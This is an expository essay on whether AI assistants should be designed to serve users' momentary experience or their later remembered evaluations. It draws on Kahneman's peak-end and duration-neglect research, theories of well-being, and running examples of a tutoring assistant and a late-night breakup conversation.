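# Whether AI assistants should serve the experiencing self or the remembering self

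## The two selves and what it means to serve one of them

The experiencing self and the remembering self are the same person considered in two ways. The experiencing self feels each moment as it passes, while the remembering self looks back, evaluates and decides what to repeat. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman set out the two terms in a lecture, *The riddle of experience vs. memory* (2010), and illustrated them with questions a doctor might ask. The experiencing self can answer "Does it hurt now when I touch you here?", and the remembering self answers "How have you been feeling lately?" The answers often differ. An AI assistant can affect both how a person feels while using it and what the person thinks of the exchange afterwards. When improving one makes the other worse, the people who build assistants have to decide which matters more.

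This report will return to two cases. In one, a woman writes to an assistant at one in the morning, a few hours after a breakup. She wants the distress to stop, and she wants to hear that her former partner was entirely to blame. The assistant can tell her that, or it can sympathise and ask what happened, which may hurt more that night. In the other, a student pastes in an algebra problem due the next day and asks for the answer. The assistant can give it in seconds, or it can offer hints and make him work the problem out, which will take half an hour he will not enjoy.

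### What is felt, remembered and chosen

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two senses of the word "utility". Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, used it to refer to pleasure and pain, a sense Kahneman and colleagues call experienced utility. Most economists now use it for what Kahneman and colleagues call decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which economists infer from what the person chooses.

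In the paper's opening example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no reason to favour either toaster, so his decision utility for the two is equal even though one of them hurts him. An assistant that learned his wishes only from a log of his choices would conclude that both toasters suited him equally well, and would have no grounds for steering him to the right one. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the patient differs less from other people than economists commonly assume, since people with normal memories also base their choices on recollections that misrepresent how an episode felt.

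Their account starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, with zero as neutral. People can report it on the spot, and physiological measurements can supplement what they report. An episode is a stretch of time that someone evaluates as one thing, such as a lesson or a conversation. Its total utility is instant utility added up over the whole duration. If u(t) is instant utility at time t, and the episode runs from time 0 to time T, then:

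total utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

When the feeling stays constant, the sum is its level multiplied by the number of minutes it lasts. The sum can continue past the end of an episode and include separate stretches of time. Kahneman and colleagues, for example, treat a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and storytelling as a single extended outcome. They derive the rule of addition from a small set of axioms, but apply it only where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that pleasure and pain are the relevant standard.

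Remembered utility is a person's later judgment of how good or bad an episode was. An observer could calculate total utility from a complete record of the moments, but remembered utility has to come from the person looking back. In experiments, it tends to be close to the average of the episode's most intense moment and its final moment (the peak-end rule), and the episode's length has little independent effect (duration neglect). Predicted utility is a belief about how a future outcome will feel, and it can also be wrong. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which people had the same ice cream, yogurt or music repeatedly for a week and could not predict how their liking for it would change.

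The student with the algebra problem has all of these. He expects half an hour of hints to be miserable (predicted utility), so he asks for the answer instead (decision utility). If the assistant gives him hints anyway, he feels good or bad at each moment (instant utility), those feelings add up over the session (total utility), and at the end he judges the session as a whole (remembered utility). His forecast, his choice and his final judgment can all differ from the total.

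Two further terms concern whole lives. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going by their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes it as a favourable attitude toward one's life as a whole, and distinguishes it from hedonism, which identifies happiness with the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Narrative value is the value a life is said to have because of how its parts relate. David Velleman argues for it in *Well-Being and Time*, where one example compares two versions of a life with ten years of a troubled marriage. In one, the couple divorce and the person goes on to a happy second marriage. In the other, the first marriage matures into a happy one. Velleman stipulates that the person is equally well off at every moment in both versions, but he thinks the second life may be better because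 the bad years became the foundation of the later happiness. If he is right, adding up the moments of a life isn't enough to determine how good it was.

Kahneman's lecture describes the two selves as very different entities and even speaks of a tyranny of the remembering self. Taken literally, this would mean the assistant has two clients and must be fair to both. The subtitle of Kahneman and Riis's chapter *Living, and thinking about it* is more cautious, and its phrase "two perspectives on life" fits the cases better. The student who hates the twelfth minute of the lesson is the same student who later sits the exam. When he looks back he is also feeling something, so even remembering is part of the experiencing self's life. An assistant that serves one self over the other lets one of a person's two perspectives decide what counts as a benefit to that person.

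### Three lessons with numbers

Suppose the student could rate how he feels on a scale where zero is neutral and every one-point difference means the same amount, so that the ratings can be added. Lesson A is 30 minutes of hard, guided work at a steady −3. Lesson B is the same 30 minutes followed by 10 minutes of easier revision at −1. In lesson C, the student spends 30 minutes copying down answers from the tutor, mildly pleased at +1. The peak-end score is the average of the ratings at the most intense moment and the last one, so for lesson B it is the average of −3 and −1.

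| Lesson | How it feels | Total utility | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes at −3 | −90 | −3 |
| B | 30 minutes at −3, then 10 minutes at −1 | −100 | −2 |
| C | 30 minutes at +1 | +30 | +1 |

Lesson A has higher total utility than lesson B, because B contains everything unpleasant in A plus ten more unpleasant minutes. But B has the higher peak-end score, because its milder ending raises the average, so a student whose memory follows the peak-end rule will choose to repeat B. Experience and memory therefore conflict. If the extra ten minutes teach nothing, a tutor who adds them makes the student's evening more unpleasant but leaves the student with a better memory of it.

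Lesson C comes first on both measures, which is easy to overlook because hard teaching seems like an obvious case for favoring the remembering self. A student who judges the evening only by how it felt will prefer C, both during the lesson and afterward. The case for A or B has to rest on something after the lesson or outside it. The student may feel better in later weeks because he can do the problems, he may decide the lesson was worth it once he has seen the exam, or understanding algebra may be good for him whatever he feels or thinks about it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

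### Three contrasts that are easy to run together

An assistant that serves the experiencing self would consider how the user will feel later, not only what feels good at the moment. Total utility includes future moments, and Kahneman and colleagues give them the same weight as present ones. They point out that discounting the future creates a bias toward actions with immediate benefits and long-term costs, including many self-destructive practices, and that a time-neutral view avoids this bias.

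Lesson C beats lesson A by 120 points on the night. But suppose that what the student learned in lesson A makes his homework feel one point better for five minutes a day. After 24 days he has made up the difference, and from then on lesson A has the higher total. A sacrifice that is outweighed by later good feeling is therefore no objection to total utility, because it raises the total. Similarly, if hearing that her partner was to blame for the breakup brings the woman an hour of relief and then two weeks of brooding, saying it lowers total utility, and we can conclude this without asking what she later thinks of the conversation.

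A later benefit also doesn't have to depend on memory. Kahneman asks his audience to imagine a vacation after which a drug will erase every memory of it, and to consider whether they would still choose the same one. In *TED Talks*, an online discussion thread about the lecture, one commenter answered with a vacation of physical training and healthy eating, whose effects would remain after the memories were erased. Similarly, the student may forget the evening altogether and still know how to solve the equation. Another commenter observed that memories affect a person only when recalled, and that recalling is itself an experience. On that view, the pleasure of a good memory already counts toward total utility for as long as it lasts, which may not be long. Kahneman estimated that over four years he had spent about 25 minutes recalling a three-week trip to Antarctica, the best vacation he had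 ever had, though he allowed that he might have an unusually small appetite for memories. Painful memories could well occupy more time. Someone who has just been through a breakup may go over the last conversation for hours, and the pain of those hours also counts toward total utility.

A separate contrast is between asking what someone felt during a stretch of time and asking how they judge it, and it applies to any stretch. Kahneman and Riis give the example of a music lover who listens raptly to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end, which produces a shocking sound. People say of such an incident that the ending ruined the whole experience. Kahneman and Riis reply that the half hour of pleasure still happened, and only the memory of it was spoiled.

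The same divergence can appear in measurements of whole lives. Kahneman and Riis describe a study in which 1,018 working women in Texas reconstructed the previous day episode by episode and reported how they had felt in each. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but felt slightly better during the day. A developer who wanted to help people after a separation could therefore get opposite results from measuring mood and measuring satisfaction. The study doesn't establish that divorce caused either difference, since the two groups may have differed in other ways.

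The distinction between feeling and judgment is independent of the distinction between now and later. The student can feel frustrated during the lesson and judge it a waste of time as soon as it ends. In June he can feel at ease in the exam hall, and at the end of the year he can judge the lesson worthwhile. Frustration tonight and ease in June are both feelings, so the contrast between them involves no evaluation. To find a conflict between experience and evaluation, one has to ask how the same outcome felt and how it was judged, and get different rankings, as with lessons A and B.

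How a life seems to the person living it can also differ from how it goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person and sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists of pleasure. Desire theorists judge it by whether people get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain things benefit a person regardless of the person's attitudes. James Griffin's *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’* (1998) describes such a list, which includes happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations. The best-known argument for looking beyond experience is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they believed everything was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, presumably because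 they want to do things and have friends, and the machine would only give them the impression of doing so.

This contrast matters for assistants because both selves can be mistaken together. The student might take lesson C, enjoy it, remember it fondly and wrongly believe for the rest of his life that he understands algebra. His experience and his evaluation would agree, but an objective list theorist would still say that he lacks knowledge. The woman who accepts that her partner was to blame for everything may find the belief comforting tonight and still endorse it a year later, even if it is false. Life satisfaction does not rule out such mistakes, since a person can be satisfied with a life they have misunderstood. Narrative value is harder to classify. Whether a struggle led to a success is partly a matter of fact, but in Velleman's example it also matters whether the person regards the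 ten bad years as a dead loss or as a foundation.

### What "serving" can mean for an assistant

An assistant can serve either self through its training, through the standard its developers use to evaluate it, or through how it acts in a particular conversation. A claim about one of these is not necessarily true of the others.

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce responses that people rate or choose highly. A person who rates a finished response is looking back on it, even if only a few seconds later, and a person who picks the better of two responses is revealing decision utility, so neither signal measures experience as it happens. To train on experience itself, a developer would need some measure of how users feel during the conversation. Kahneman and Riis suggest a question that could provide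 one, which is whether the respondent is impatient for the current situation to end or would prefer it to continue. They add that the answer also reflects what the person expects to happen next, so a user who dreads going to bed alone might want any conversation to continue. A developer could instead use delayed ratings, which users give days or weeks later, when they know the consequences. The woman's rating at half past one in the morning and her rating a month later are both evaluations, but one could be favorable and the other unfavorable.

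A company need not evaluate an assistant by the same measure it used for training. It could train a tutoring assistant on immediate ratings and then judge it by delayed ratings, by students' moods over the term, or by exam marks. Exam marks differ from the other measures because they reflect how one part of the student's life is going, not how it seems to him. Using a different measure for evaluation is useful because an assistant that has learned to supply answers will look like a success if the company both trains and tests it on immediate ratings.

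In a given conversation, the issue is what the assistant does next. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared two assistants for decision-making, one that offered recommendations and one that gave feedback on reasoning the user had already written down. Some participants objected to getting specific recommendations straight away because they felt excluded from the decision. According to the study, more specific suggestions are easier to act on but leave less room for the user's own reasoning. The evidence consists of participants' accounts of how they worked, so it doesn't show which assistant left them better off. A tutoring assistant faces the same choice each time it decides between giving a hint and giving a solution.

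The student asked for the solution, and that gives the assistant a reason to provide it even if lesson A would do him more good. Kahneman and colleagues deny that their findings support paternalism, though the findings do weaken the common argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them. They think the better reasons for restraint are the value of freedom and the risk that people with coercive power will abuse it. Both reasons apply even if the student is wrong about what would help him with algebra.

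## How memory evaluates an experience

In the example of the three lessons, a student whose memory follows the peak-end rule prefers the lesson with more unpleasantness. Most of the evidence for this rule comes from experiments in which researchers recorded how people felt during an episode and afterwards asked them to evaluate it.

### Films and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students a series of short, plotless films. Some were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and others were hard to watch, such as medical footage of an amputation. Each of the twelve test films had two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and every student saw the long version of half the films and the short version of the rest. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good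 or bad they felt from second to second. After each film, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

A correlation of 0 means that one number doesn't help predict another, and a correlation of 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. *Back to Bentham?*, by Kahneman and colleagues, reports that the average of the peak and final ratings correlated .77 with the overall evaluation for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the film's length correlated only .06 with the evaluation for pleasant films and −.02 for unpleasant ones. Longer unpleasant films got somewhat worse evaluations before this adjustment, but viewers' discomfort kept rising as those films went on, so longer films also had a worse peak and ending.

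Viewers of the long clip of waves breaking on a beach gave it 45 out of 100, while viewers of the short clip gave it 51, even though the long clip's viewers felt positive throughout, on average. The extra pleasant footage seems to have made the memory less pleasant, although only 16 people saw each version and the gap for a single clip could be chance. The study is better evidence for duration neglect than for the special importance of endings. The peak alone predicted evaluations of the pleasant films about as well as the peak-end average, and it predicted evaluations of the unpleasant films better (.76).

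In a second experiment, 96 other students ranked the same films at the end of the session. Those who had not known they would have to rank them gave length even less weight, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the pleasant films, the delay also raised the ranking of a puppy playing with a flower and lowered that of the waves. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that people judging from memory were partly rating the idea of each film, and that a puppy is a more appealing idea than waves, whatever the two were like to watch. A user who rates a conversation weeks later might also be partly rating the idea of it.

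Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern at a hospital in Toronto among patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain. Kahneman and colleagues report that this rating correlated .67 with the peak-end average but only .03 with the length of the examination, although some examinations lasted many times longer than others. The patients neglected length even though the question asked for a total. The researchers also asked the doctors whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, and the doctors' answers were also almost unrelated to the length of the procedure (.05).

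Painful endings may coincide with other things that make an examination unpleasant, so correlations can't settle whether the ending itself matters. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this by randomly assigning 682 patients to a normal examination or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time was mildly uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came just before. Patients did not know which version they were having. Those who had the extended version reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and later rated the whole examination better (4.4 against 4.9, where higher is worse).

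The researchers also hoped that a better memory would bring more patients back for repeat examinations. Over about five years, 53 percent of the extended group and 48 percent of the others returned. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, their reasons for the examination and what the doctors had found.

The trial shows that a gentler ending improves the memory of a procedure. It is weaker evidence that people can remember an experience with more total pain as less painful. The extended examinations were only about a minute longer on average, and average pain in that group was slightly lower, perhaps by chance. Total pain, calculated as average pain multiplied by minutes, was just under 100 in both groups. A clearer test would put the same person through both a shorter and a longer version of the same experience. The later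 section on hindsight discusses whether a doctor may prolong a procedure to improve the patient's memory of it.

### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students complete two cold-water trials. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter warmed the water by about one degree without telling him. Half the students did the short trial first. Each student then chose which trial to repeat.

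Of the 32 students, 22 (69 percent) chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more. Someone trying to suffer as little as possible would have chosen the short trial. The students' running pain reports, on a scale from 0 to 14, help to explain the result. For 21 students, pain fell noticeably as the water warmed, from a mean of 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at the end. If 8.5 was about their peak pain, the peak-end score was about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. Of these 21 students, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, so the peak-end rule predicts that they would remember the two trials as about equally bad. Five of them chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

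Reporting pain continuously might have drawn the students' attention to the worst and last moments. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 37 new people who gave no running reports, and 24 of them (65 percent) chose the long trial.

On average, the students in the main experiment judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but that judgment correlated only weakly with their choices (.16). After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense." The students' choices correlated much more strongly with their comparison of how much discomfort each trial had caused (.80), and most of them wrongly believed that the long trial had caused less.

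Schreiber and Kahneman got a similar result with noise. In one pair, people heard ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels, then chose which to hear again. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people significantly preferred the longer sound in pairs like this. They had little time to forget, because one sound immediately followed the other. They also didn't learn from practice, since the pattern stayed the same over a series of ten decisions, five of which compared a long sound with a short one.

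### A moment that stands for the whole

Fredrickson and Kahneman compare memory to a film and to a set of snapshots. If memory were like a film, a person could replay an episode and estimate its total pleasure or pain. If it is more like a set of snapshots, the person has only a few striking moments to consult, and these don't show how long the episode lasted. The experiments favour the snapshot view. Kahneman and colleagues propose that people construct a representative moment, more like a collage than a record of any one instant, and judge the whole episode by how they feel about that moment. The worst and last moments of the episode shape this representative moment, but its duration doesn't.

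Barbara Fredrickson has also suggested why people judge an experience by its peak and its end. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier, 2014) summarises her view that people learn from the peak how enjoyable or threatening an experience can get, and from the end that they can get through it. This would make the rule a sensible shortcut for deciding whether to face something again, even if it is a poor way to add up pain.

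On this account, people know how long an episode lasted but give its length little weight, because it does not come to mind when they judge how bad the episode was. In an earlier experiment, Varey and Kahneman found the same neglect in people who had felt no pain themselves. Participants read series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than the series 2, 5, 8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort.

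Participants in that experiment judged the series one at a time. In unpublished experiments reported by Kahneman and colleagues, people who saw a long and a short series side by side almost always avoided the one that was worse in some respect and better in none. If people valued a gentle ending enough to accept extra pain for it, they should still choose the longer series when they can see both. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that a student in the cold-water experiment who was offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would turn it down to keep his hand in the slowly warming tub. The mistake may therefore come from comparing one remembered feeling with another, and the choice of the long trial is poor evidence that people don't care how long pain lasts.

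The side-by-side result is less secure than the others because it is unpublished and concerns hypothetical pain. People reading a row of numbers may also reason more carefully than people recalling something they felt. But the difference between comparing experiences side by side and judging them from memory matters for an assistant that learns from its users' ratings, because users normally rate one conversation at a time or go back to the tutor they remember most fondly. If the student prefers lesson B to lesson A from memory, he may just be making the cold-water mistake. A developer has better reason to think the student values the easier ending if he still prefers B after seeing the extra ten minutes on a chart of both evenings.

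### Longer and more mixed experiences

Kahneman and colleagues point out that all their experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A conversation with an assistant may differ in all of these ways. The student has to work during the lesson, and the woman who writes after her breakup may feel angry, comforted and ashamed within the same half hour.

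In one early study of conversation, Fredrickson had pairs of strangers talk for three half-hour sessions and then asked for their overall impression of the relationship. Some believed they would not meet again, and others expected to meet on another day. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that feelings during the last conversation corresponded strongly with the overall impression among people who thought the relationship was over, and not at all among those who expected it to continue. So the last moment may matter more when it seems to be an ending. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening may not see any one conversation as an ending, and if so, a warm sign-off would improve their overall impression less than the cold-water results suggest.

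Expectations can also change how a pleasant moment counts in hindsight. Carmon and Kahneman put people in simulated queues and recorded how they felt. People who joined an unusually short queue were hopeful and stayed in a good mood for quite a while, even when the queue moved slowly. When they gave up hope of a short wait, their mood turned sharply negative. Their evaluation of the whole wait reflected only this disappointment at the end, and the earlier peak in their mood apparently had no effect.

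*From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019) tested an experience that mixes good and bad feelings. Forty students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes, in which the viewer is an android whom two scientists have just brought to consciousness. The mood is celebratory until one scientist kills the other and then switches the viewer off. Average ratings over the whole film were a better predictor of how students remembered it than the peak and the end were. However, the students rated the separate scenes after the film, while retelling the story. Because those ratings were already memories, they may have been closer to the overall evaluation than a record made during the film would have been.

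Strijbosch and colleagues also describe a study of holidays in which the peak-end rule predicted people's evaluations on the day after the trip and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. Other studies of ordinary pleasures have given mixed results. In the review by Schäfer and colleagues, one study of meals found that neither the peak nor the end mattered more than any other part, while another found that only the peak did. By contrast, among people with rheumatoid arthritis, the peak-end average predicted the evaluation of overall pain better than the average of all moments. Schäfer and colleagues note that almost all the evidence for the rule comes from negative experiences.

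A well-known 2008 study by Do, Rupert and Wolford reported that people judged small gifts by the peak-end rule. Under this rule, someone who receives a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one should be less satisfied than someone who receives only the better gift. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three experiments, with 988 people aged 2 to 97, that failed to replicate this effect.

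The conditions under which people make the judgment matter as well. In research that Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, review, the peak-end pattern disappeared when the task was easy and nothing distracted the participants. That fits the idea of a shortcut that people use when keeping track of everything would be too much work. (Researchers have also found peak-end effects in study sessions, which the section on tutoring takes up.)

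### The peak-end score against a plain average

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results in their meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found that the peak-end score correlated .58 with people's later evaluations (95 percent confidence interval .49 to .66). It predicted those evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the overall trend did, and duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted them about as well as the peak-end score.

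Individual studies differ on how well the average, the peak and the end of an experience predict how people remember it. In the randomized colonoscopy trial, average pain predicted patients' memories better (.56) than peak pain (.44) or final pain (.33), but Redelmeier and colleagues do not report how well the peak and the end predicted them in combination. Schäfer and colleagues had 54 students listen to 11 complete songs and continuously report how strongly they felt. The students' evaluations of each song mainly followed the average, though the peaks and the end also contributed independently. Lim and colleagues had 66 men evaluate sequences of pictures. The average again predicted their evaluations best, and the peak and the end still helped to predict them.

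The two rules are hard to separate because an episode with a terrible peak or ending usually has a bad average too. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, had enough data to look for an effect of peaks and ends beyond the average. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland answered short surveys several times a day, giving 131,575 reports of their current feelings. At the end they judged their well-being in retrospect. Peaks and ends influenced these judgments more than their share of the four weeks would warrant. The size of the effect depended on the wording of the question and on whether the researchers defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week. The best or worst week had more influence than the best or worst moment. This is the strongest evidence that something like the peak-end rule operates in everyday life, though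 in a milder form than the cold-water experiment would suggest.

The plain average leaves out duration, just as the peak-end score does, so its success doesn't show that remembered utility is close to total utility. Lesson A has an average of −3, and the ten milder minutes in lesson B raise its average to −2.5, although B's total is lower. A student who remembered each lesson by its exact average would still choose B. Similarly, the milder last 30 seconds of the long cold-water trial improve its average as well as its peak-end score. Duration neglect and the mistaken choices it leads to would therefore remain even if the peak-end rule were wrong in detail.

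The two rules give different scores when one moment differs sharply from the rest. Suppose a student feels +1 for the first 29 minutes of a lesson, then −6 in the last minute because the assistant makes a remark about his ability. The average is still about +0.8, but the peak-end score is −6. If the studies of music and everyday life are a guide, his rating would fall somewhere between the two. A developer who used it to measure the whole half hour would underestimate how good the lesson had been, although the low rating would help the developer find the remark.

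### What a rating leaves out

Remembered utility is therefore an incomplete summary of an episode, and how much it omits depends on the episode. When a short exchange has the same tone throughout, its peak, end and average are nearly the same, so the rating mainly omits how long the exchange lasted. As a partial remedy, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how they felt on average, then combining the answers. A company that runs an assistant already has the durations in its logs. If the student reports an average of −3 for lesson A and −2.5 for lesson B, multiplying by 30 and 40 minutes gives −90 and −100, which correctly ranks lesson B as worse.

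That remedy would reveal less about the woman's conversation after her breakup. The same average could describe an hour of mild sadness or an hour in which great distress gave way to relief. If she gives the rating a month later, she may also be judging the idea of having talked to an assistant that night, as the students seem to have judged the idea of a puppy. To learn how the hour felt, a developer would have to ask her during it. In the film and pain experiments, reporting feelings along the way had little or no effect on later evaluations, but a prompt to rate her mood could be much more intrusive while she is describing her breakup.

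## The argument that momentary experience measures welfare

Since a later rating leaves out so much, a researcher might prefer to ignore it and record the moments themselves. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, proposes keeping a dense record of instant utility, which is how good or bad each moment was, and defines a person's objective happiness as the average of instant utility over a period. For periods of equal length, the average and the total rank people in the same order. The word "objective" refers to the calculation, which combines subjective reports without requiring anyone to remember anything.

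The argument that this quantity measures welfare, and not only mood, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's welfare consists in how life feels to that person.
2. People live in moments, so how a life feels depends on how its moments feel.
3. Each moment counts in proportion to its duration, whenever it occurs.
4. People who look back often misreport their moments.
5. Therefore, where memory and experience conflict, experience should win.

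Kahneman and Riis cite an estimate that the psychological present lasts up to three seconds, which gives about 20,000 moments in a waking day and more than 500 million in a life of 70 years. Nearly all of them are forgotten, so if welfare lies in the moments, memory retains very little of it.

Kahneman and colleagues argue for the claims about moments and memory, but they don't endorse the claim that welfare consists in how life feels. They leave that to a separate value judgement, and they think experience is the relevant criterion for some human outcomes but not all. Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, notes that Kahneman elsewhere called objective happiness both a first approximation to well-being and a significant constituent of it, and that in 1999 he wanted policy to aim at it instead of at satisfaction. Justifying that policy requires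 something close to the whole argument, because if objective happiness is only one constituent of well-being, the others could sometimes outweigh it.

### The axioms and the theorem

Kahneman and colleagues derive the rule of addition from three axioms about utility profiles. A profile records instant utility at each point in an episode, and one profile can follow another to make a longer one. Under the neutrality axiom, adding a stretch in which the person feels neither good nor bad leaves total utility unchanged. Under the improvement axiom, raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Under the replacement axiom, if a profile has two parts, replacing one with a part that has higher total utility raises the total of the whole.

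Given a technical condition of continuity, total utility satisfies all three axioms exactly when it ranks profiles by

∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

This is the earlier integral with one addition: v, a function that assigns 0 to 0 and never decreases as instant utility rises.

The theorem includes v because it assumes only that people can rank moments from worse to better and recognise a neutral one, not that they can say how much worse an intense pain is than a mild one. For example, one episode might last 30 minutes at −3 and another 100 minutes at −1. If v leaves the ratings unchanged, the totals are −90 and −100, so the longer episode is worse. If v turns −3 into −9 and leaves −1 unchanged, the totals are −270 and −100, so the shorter episode is worse. Kahneman and colleagues prove a second theorem for ratings whose differences are meaningful. It doesn't need v, and the total is the plain sum, as in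 the example of the three lessons.

Some comparisons come out the same whatever v is. Lesson B was lesson A followed by ten minutes at −1. Adding ten neutral minutes to lesson A leaves its total unchanged, by the neutrality axiom. Lowering those minutes from 0 to −1 cannot raise the total, by the improvement axiom. So lesson B is no better than lesson A, and the long cold-water trial is no better than the short one for the same reason. Neither proof uses the replacement axiom, so someone who doesn't accept that welfare is a sum can still think that the students who chose the long trial made a mistake.

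The replacement axiom is needed to get from these modest claims to addition. A rule that scores an episode by its worst moment, or by zero if no moment was bad, satisfies the neutrality and improvement axioms even though it ignores duration. But it violates the replacement axiom. If the student's evening consists of a lesson whose worst moment is −3 and a supper whose worst moment is −2, the rule scores the evening at −3. A better supper, with a worst moment of −1, leaves that score unchanged, but the replacement axiom requires it to rise.

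Kahneman and colleagues call this the crucial axiom because it makes stretches of time separable, meaning that if one stretch is better than another, it remains better whatever comes before or after it. They divide time into equal intervals and use a result of W. M. Gorman's to show that, given separability, each interval has its own value and the total is the sum of these values. By the neutrality axiom, a stretch surrounded only by neutral time is worth the same wherever it falls, so every interval has the same value function. The improvement axiom ensures that this function never decreases.

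Total utility depends only on how much time the person spends at each level, so the order of the moments makes no difference. If the student did lesson B backwards, with the easy revision first, the total would still be −100, although the peak-end score would fall from −2 to −3. Philosophers who value improvement over the course of a life for its own sake reject the claim that order makes no difference, as the section on the shape of a life explains.

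### Scoring a moment apart from its surroundings

Kahneman and Riis say that the axioms concern the order of feelings, not of events. The order of events still matters in everyday life, as in their example of a rich lunch and a strenuous game of tennis, which are better with the tennis first. Playing straight after lunch makes the tennis less enjoyable, and a record of the player's feelings would include the difference.

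Their other example is someone who wins the lottery twice in successive months. Winning $1,000 and then $1 million brings more joy than the reverse, because $1,000 means little to a new millionaire. After the million, it might take $100,000 to produce the joy that $1,000 would have brought as a first win. If so, Kahneman and Riis see nothing unreasonable in saying that $1,000 followed by $1 million has the same total utility as $1 million followed by $100,000.

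People who measure welfare by momentary experience give no extra weight to important moments, such as graduating from college. People look forward to graduating for a long time and often recall it afterwards, and it can change their circumstances and how they see themselves. All of this affects how they feel at other times, and those feelings are already included in the total of their momentary experience.

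This defence works only if each moment's score reflects everything relevant about that moment, including the effects of what came before and of what the person expects next. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, asks when anyone could be confident of this and proposes two conditions that the separate value judgement might involve.

One condition is that the measurement must be comprehensive, including every relevant part of what the person feels at that moment. A guest who rates her happiness at a party may report only how much she is enjoying the party and leave out her excitement about a new puppy or her worry about a medical test. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. The woman writing to an assistant after her breakup could report relief at its last message while still feeling wretched about everything else.

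The other condition is personal independence, which an episode meets if it could be inserted into a life without changing any other part of that life. Read cannot think of a realistic example, and he notes that a painful colonoscopy is certainly not one. Measuring over a longer period captures more of an episode's consequences, but always misses some unless the period covers the whole life. He provisionally concludes that there may be few or no cases in which total utility can serve as the standard, short of measuring a whole life with procedures that do not yet exist.

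The objection is serious for anyone who wants to score an assistant's conversations one at a time. An algebra lesson is supposed to change later episodes, so researchers can't tell how much good it did from its 30 minutes alone. Total utility can still help them compare assistants. As Read himself observes, researchers can measure how good a moment is without working out how much each cause contributed to the feeling. A company could randomly assign students to a tutor that gives hints or one that gives answers, and record how both groups feel over the next month, at school and at home as well as in lessons. The difference between the groups' averages would estimate the effect on total utility during that month, but not any later effects.

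### Whether feeling is all that matters

Even a perfect record of feelings might leave out something that matters. Read considers Vincent van Gogh, or at least the van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master painting and got no reward for it. His life may have had less total utility than an unremarkable but contented one, but he might still have preferred his own.

Nozick's experience machine raises the same doubt in a more general form. If welfare consists only in how life feels, a woman offered the machine has every reason to plug in, as far as her own welfare goes. Nozick thought that people want real achievements and friends. He thought they also want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain is not a person of any particular kind.

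A hedonist can question what a refusal would prove. Refusing is a choice, and the cold-water experiment showed that people can choose the outcome that feels worse. People who imagine the tank may worry that it will break down, find it disgusting, or prefer the life they know. In a reversed case that tests for this last motive, the woman learns that she has been in the machine all along and can now leave for a real life she does not remember. If she would rather stay, some of the original refusals may have come from a preference for the status quo. But if she would leave even for a life that felt no better, she seems to care about something besides how her life feels.

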